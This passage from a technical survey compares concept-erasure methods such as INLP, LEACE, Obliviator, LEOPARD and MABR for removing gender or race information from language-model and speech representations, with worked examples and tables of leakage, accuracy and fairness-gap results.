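Adversarial training on text has to adjust the encoder, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model and is impossible for a developer who has only the model's output. Concept erasure usually leaves the encoder unchanged. The developer applies a function to the finished representation h, chosen so that attackers can no longer read the protected attribute s from the result.

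### Deleting directions

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict s from h. Its score is w · h plus a constant, with w scaled to length 1.
2. Replace h with h − (w · h)w. The score is now the same for everyone, so this classifier is useless.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the result, and repeat until none beats the majority guess.

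Suppose h has two numbers. Women average (2, 1), men average (0, 0), and the groups are equally large. The first number varies more within each group, so the classifier gives more weight to the second number and learns w = (0.6, 0.8). For a woman with h = (5, 0), w · h is 3, so the second step gives (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4).

| | Women's average | Men's average | This woman |
|---|---|---|---|
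| Original | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| INLP, one round | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0) | (3.2, −2.4) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean Projection | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −2) |
| LEACE | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (3, −1) |

After one round the averages still differ, so a second classifier can use the remaining difference. The second round deletes the only remaining direction, and with it all other information about the person. Real representations have hundreds of directions, but INLP can remove many of them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers on BERT representations, each made up of 768 numbers.

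Mean Projection removes only the direction between the average representations of the two groups. On word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this single projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the rest of the embeddings less.

R-LACE, or relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, turns the choice of directions into a game. A linear adversary picks w to predict s from the projected representation, and the eraser picks the projection P that makes the adversary's best result as bad as possible:

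max over P, min over w, of the average loss in predicting s from w · (Ph)

The developer chooses in advance how many directions P can remove. Because both players are linear, a relaxed version of the game is much more stable to train than a game between neural networks.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, needs no game. As Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) explain in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, linear erasure requires every group to have the same average representation. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to h. For two groups, the formula reduces to

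h ← h − [w · (h − m) / (w · d)] d

where m is the overall average, d is the difference between the groups' averages and w is the least-squares classifier's direction. In the example, m = (1, 0.5), d = (2, 1) and w · d = 2. The woman's score is 2 above average, so LEACE subtracts d once and gives (3, −1).

INLP's protection holds to the extent that no further linear classifier succeeds. R-LACE's protection depends on how fully the game reaches its solution. LEACE's protection is exact on the data used to fit it, but it applies to a classifier's loss, not to every possible rule. In the two-bit code from the section on attackers, both groups already have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing, and a simple linear rule or a small network could still exploit the code.

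Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to embeddings of words with strong gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer could still predict it with 85.0% accuracy.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP by replacing the linear classifiers with neural networks. It moves each h along a network's gradient to that network's decision boundary for s. This can remove nonlinear patterns, but an attacker may find patterns that these networks missed.

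### Measuring dependence without an adversary

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the kernel measure that did well on tables. HSIC considers pairs of smooth functions, one of h and one of s, and adds up the squares of their covariances. Its formula is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KCLC)

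K holds the similarity between each pair of people's representations, L holds the similarity between their values of s, C subtracts averages, and n is the number of people.

Suppose h is −1 or 1 for women, equally often, and 0 for all men. Because h averages 0 for both sexes, LEACE leaves it unchanged, even though h² identifies everyone's sex. With a kernel that equals 1 for identical values, 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.0625 at a distance of 2, the average similarity is 0.53 between two random women, 1 between two men, and 0.5 between a woman and a man. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is proportional to HSIC for two groups, is 0.53 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.53, so HSIC detects the difference between the sexes that LEACE misses.

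Earlier kernel methods applied a linear eraser in a single kernel's feature space, so an attacker could still recover the protected attribute s by combining those features nonlinearly. Obliviator measures the dependence between its own output and s, and alternates between two steps.

First, it trains a small encoder for a few dozen passes to minimise

HSIC(h′, s) − τ₁ HSIC(h′, h) − τ₂ HSIC(h′, hᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(h′, y)

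where h′ is the new representation, h the original, hᵢ the input to this round and y the outcome to predict. The τs set how much each kind of useful information counts. Without outcome labels, the developer drops the last term.

Second, it solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of h′ that covary as strongly as possible with h, hᵢ and y but have zero covariance with s. The values of these functions become the input to the next round, so that the next encoder can more easily find and keep the useful information.

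The second step also showed that one four-layer encoder had only appeared to remove the protected attribute. When Akbari and colleagues trained the encoder without this step, their neural attackers did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel reached about 80%. After they compressed the representation with the second step, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine. As with the rescaled representations of Adult, the information was still present but had been hard for those networks to learn.

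### How much earlier methods leaked

The main test uses short biographies scraped from the web, each labelled with one of 28 professions and the person's gender. Men make up 53.7% of the sample, and professors 30%. An attacker can predict gender from BERT's ordinary representation with 99.4% accuracy. Akbari and colleagues ran ten attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) on each erased representation and reported the best attacker's result.

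With a BERT model fine-tuned to predict profession, the best earlier method left an attacker 14 points above the majority guess. On the two tweet tasks with race as the protected attribute, the gap was 13 points for sentiment and 12 for mentions. The earlier methods included AdS, the adversarial scrubber that had reportedly brought new attackers close to guessing, so AdS leaked at least this much. Obliviator brought attackers close to the majority guess on all three tasks.

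Obliviator took much longer to erase gender fully than partially. On unmodified BERT representations, without profession labels, it took 22 seconds to reduce the accuracy of gender prediction to 70%, but 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender.

### What erasure costs

Akbari and colleagues also measured sentiment accuracy at several levels of erasure, using tweets encoded with DeepMoji. They varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated. In the 80% column, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English.

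| Attacker's accuracy on race | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasing race lowers accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment are unrelated, and by almost 15 points in the last column. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which biases the estimate of HSIC. The difference in base rates would limit accuracy even with a perfect estimate. If an attacker can't predict race with more than 55% accuracy, the parity gap is at most 10 points. In the last column the base rates differ by 60 points, so a classifier with a 10-point parity gap and equal error rates in both groups can be at most about 58% accurate. Under Zhao and Gordon's bound, a classifier with unequal error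 rates could reach 75%.

On the biographies, how much information about professions is lost when gender is erased also depends on the language model. GPT-2 gave results similar to BERT's, while representations from Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B kept more of this information at the same level of erasure. With profession labels, DeepSeek's representations lost little accuracy even at full erasure. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss reflects what a model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the real world. This can only be partly true, because women and men are unevenly distributed across professions, so no representation independent of gender can predict profession perfectly.

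### Two other ways to match the groups

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, returns to projections. It searches for the set of directions to keep that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure of the difference between the groups. The developer sets how many directions to keep, and distances within them stay the same. The better version applies LEACE first.

On the biographies, LEOPARD kept 150 of BERT's 768 directions. A neural attacker then predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, while accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. FaRM and KRaM, two earlier nonlinear methods, reached 55.6% and 51.4% on profession and leaked slightly more information about gender. On tweets, LEOPARD did worse than both. A projection can only keep or delete a direction, so if the protected attribute s is spread nonlinearly over many directions, LEOPARD also has to delete a lot of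 useful information.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder instead. The encoder turns h into z, and the decoder reconstructs h from z and s. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ HSIC(z, s)

The decoder receives s separately, as in Louizos and colleagues' autoencoder for tables, so z doesn't need to contain it. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of s, then z keeps as much information about h as any representation independent of s can. When z is independent of s, no attacker can use it to infer s. The reconstruction requirement keeps the model from giving everyone the same z, which would also be independent of s but useless.

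Training on a finite sample satisfies neither condition exactly. The proof also assumes that h is made from s and a second factor that is unrelated to s and holds everything worth keeping. If profession is related to gender, it can't be part of that second factor. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did little harm.

Even perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful z. In the three-record example, Balunović and colleagues' encoder meets both conditions, but its codes can be useless for predicting income.

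Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on the biographies, at about the same level of leakage. Their method used no profession labels for erasure. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without these labels.

| Language model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
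| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

If these results hold up when others run the comparison, much of the performance loss measured with Obliviator came from that method rather than from erasure itself. The rows don't cleanly rank the language models, since Llama's representations still leaked more information about the protected attributes.

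### Gradient reversal on voices

The older adversarial approach is still used on data other than text. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tried to hide gender, age and accent in representations of English speech. The main task was to tell whether two recordings came from the same speaker. They trained three adversaries, one for each attribute, against the encoder through gradient reversal.

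Without adversaries, a new neural attacker recognised gender with 91.0% accuracy. This fell to 77.7% at a fairness weight of 1 and 70.0% at 5. The AUC for matching speakers also fell, from 0.830 at a weight of 0.2 to 0.743 at 1 and 0.621 at 5. The attacker's accuracy on age and accent hardly changed between the lowest and highest weights.

It is hard to tell how much gender information was left, because 80% of the speakers are men. An attacker with 70% accuracy does worse than always guessing "man", but if it is right for 70% of the women and 70% of the men, a lot of gender information remains. The loss in speaker matching is clearer, and some of it is expected because gender helps to predict whether two voices belong to the same person.

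### Does erasure make predictions fairer?

Even complete erasure guarantees only demographic parity, not equal error rates. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods that leak less about s also have smaller gaps in true positive rates. They compared INLP, an ensemble of three diverse adversaries, their own contrastive methods, two methods that adjust training without trying to hide s, and one that uses s to make its predictions. They found no correlation between leakage and the gaps on tweets and biographies.

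Research on language models before task-specific training supports the same conclusion. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that bias measured in the model itself doesn't necessarily correlate with fairness measured in later applications. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that this is to be expected, because the two can be independent.

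However, newer erasure methods reduced the gaps. Saillenfest and Lemberger calculated the root mean square of the differences between women's and men's true positive rates across 28 professions.

| Representation of the biographies | Profession accuracy | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5% | 15.6 |
| LEOPARD, 350 directions | 72.7% | 10.4 |
| LEOPARD, 250 directions | 70.1% | 10.6 |
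| LEOPARD, 50 directions | 54.1% | 8.2 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 7.3 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 6.5 |

The smallest gaps are less impressive because they come with the largest losses of accuracy. A classifier that labeled everyone a professor would have no gap and be right about 30% of the time. LEOPARD with 350 directions is the more useful result, since it removed a third of the gap while losing seven points of accuracy.

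With Obliviator, the gap on the biographies fell from 15.7 to 4.6 points for BERT and from 15.2 to 6.6 for DeepSeek. But further erasure does not always help. In the most unbalanced tweet test, the gap in true positive rates had fallen from 38.2 to 9.2 points when an attacker's accuracy at predicting race reached 65%. Lowering that accuracy to 55% left the gap at 9.2 and raised the parity gap from 2.0 to 6.7 points, while sentiment accuracy fell by another six points. A developer who cares mainly about error rates would do better to measure them at each stage and stop early.

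### Training without protected labels

All of these methods need training texts labelled with the protected attribute. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) trains an adversary without these labels. At each layer of the language model, a detector predicts whether the main classifier will get a text right, without seeing the correct answer. If the detector is confident, the method assumes that the classifier is relying on a shortcut, such as a link between "nurse" and women, and flags the text. It also flags texts that the classifier gets wrong. Adversaries at each layer then try to tell flagged texts from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this.

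The table gives results for a fine-tuned BERT, averaged over five runs. The gaps are in true positive rates, in points.

| Method | Needs protected labels? | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 77.1% | 24.3 | 86.9% | 13.5 |
| INLP | Yes | 75.3% | 19.8 | 85.7% | 13.1 |
| R-LACE | Yes | 73.9% | 14.0 | 86.8% | 13.3 |
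| MABR | No | 76.6% | 13.7 | 85.7% | 10.1 |

MABR had the smallest gaps on both tasks. INLP and R-LACE barely changed the gap on the biographies, although INLP had roughly halved it, from 18.4 to 9.5 points, when Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT without fine-tuning.

MABR isn't designed to hide race or gender, and Yin and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could still recover them. The method can therefore be used to seek fairer predictions, but it doesn't ensure that representations are safe to share. To check whether the gaps had shrunk, a developer would still need to know the protected attribute for some people.
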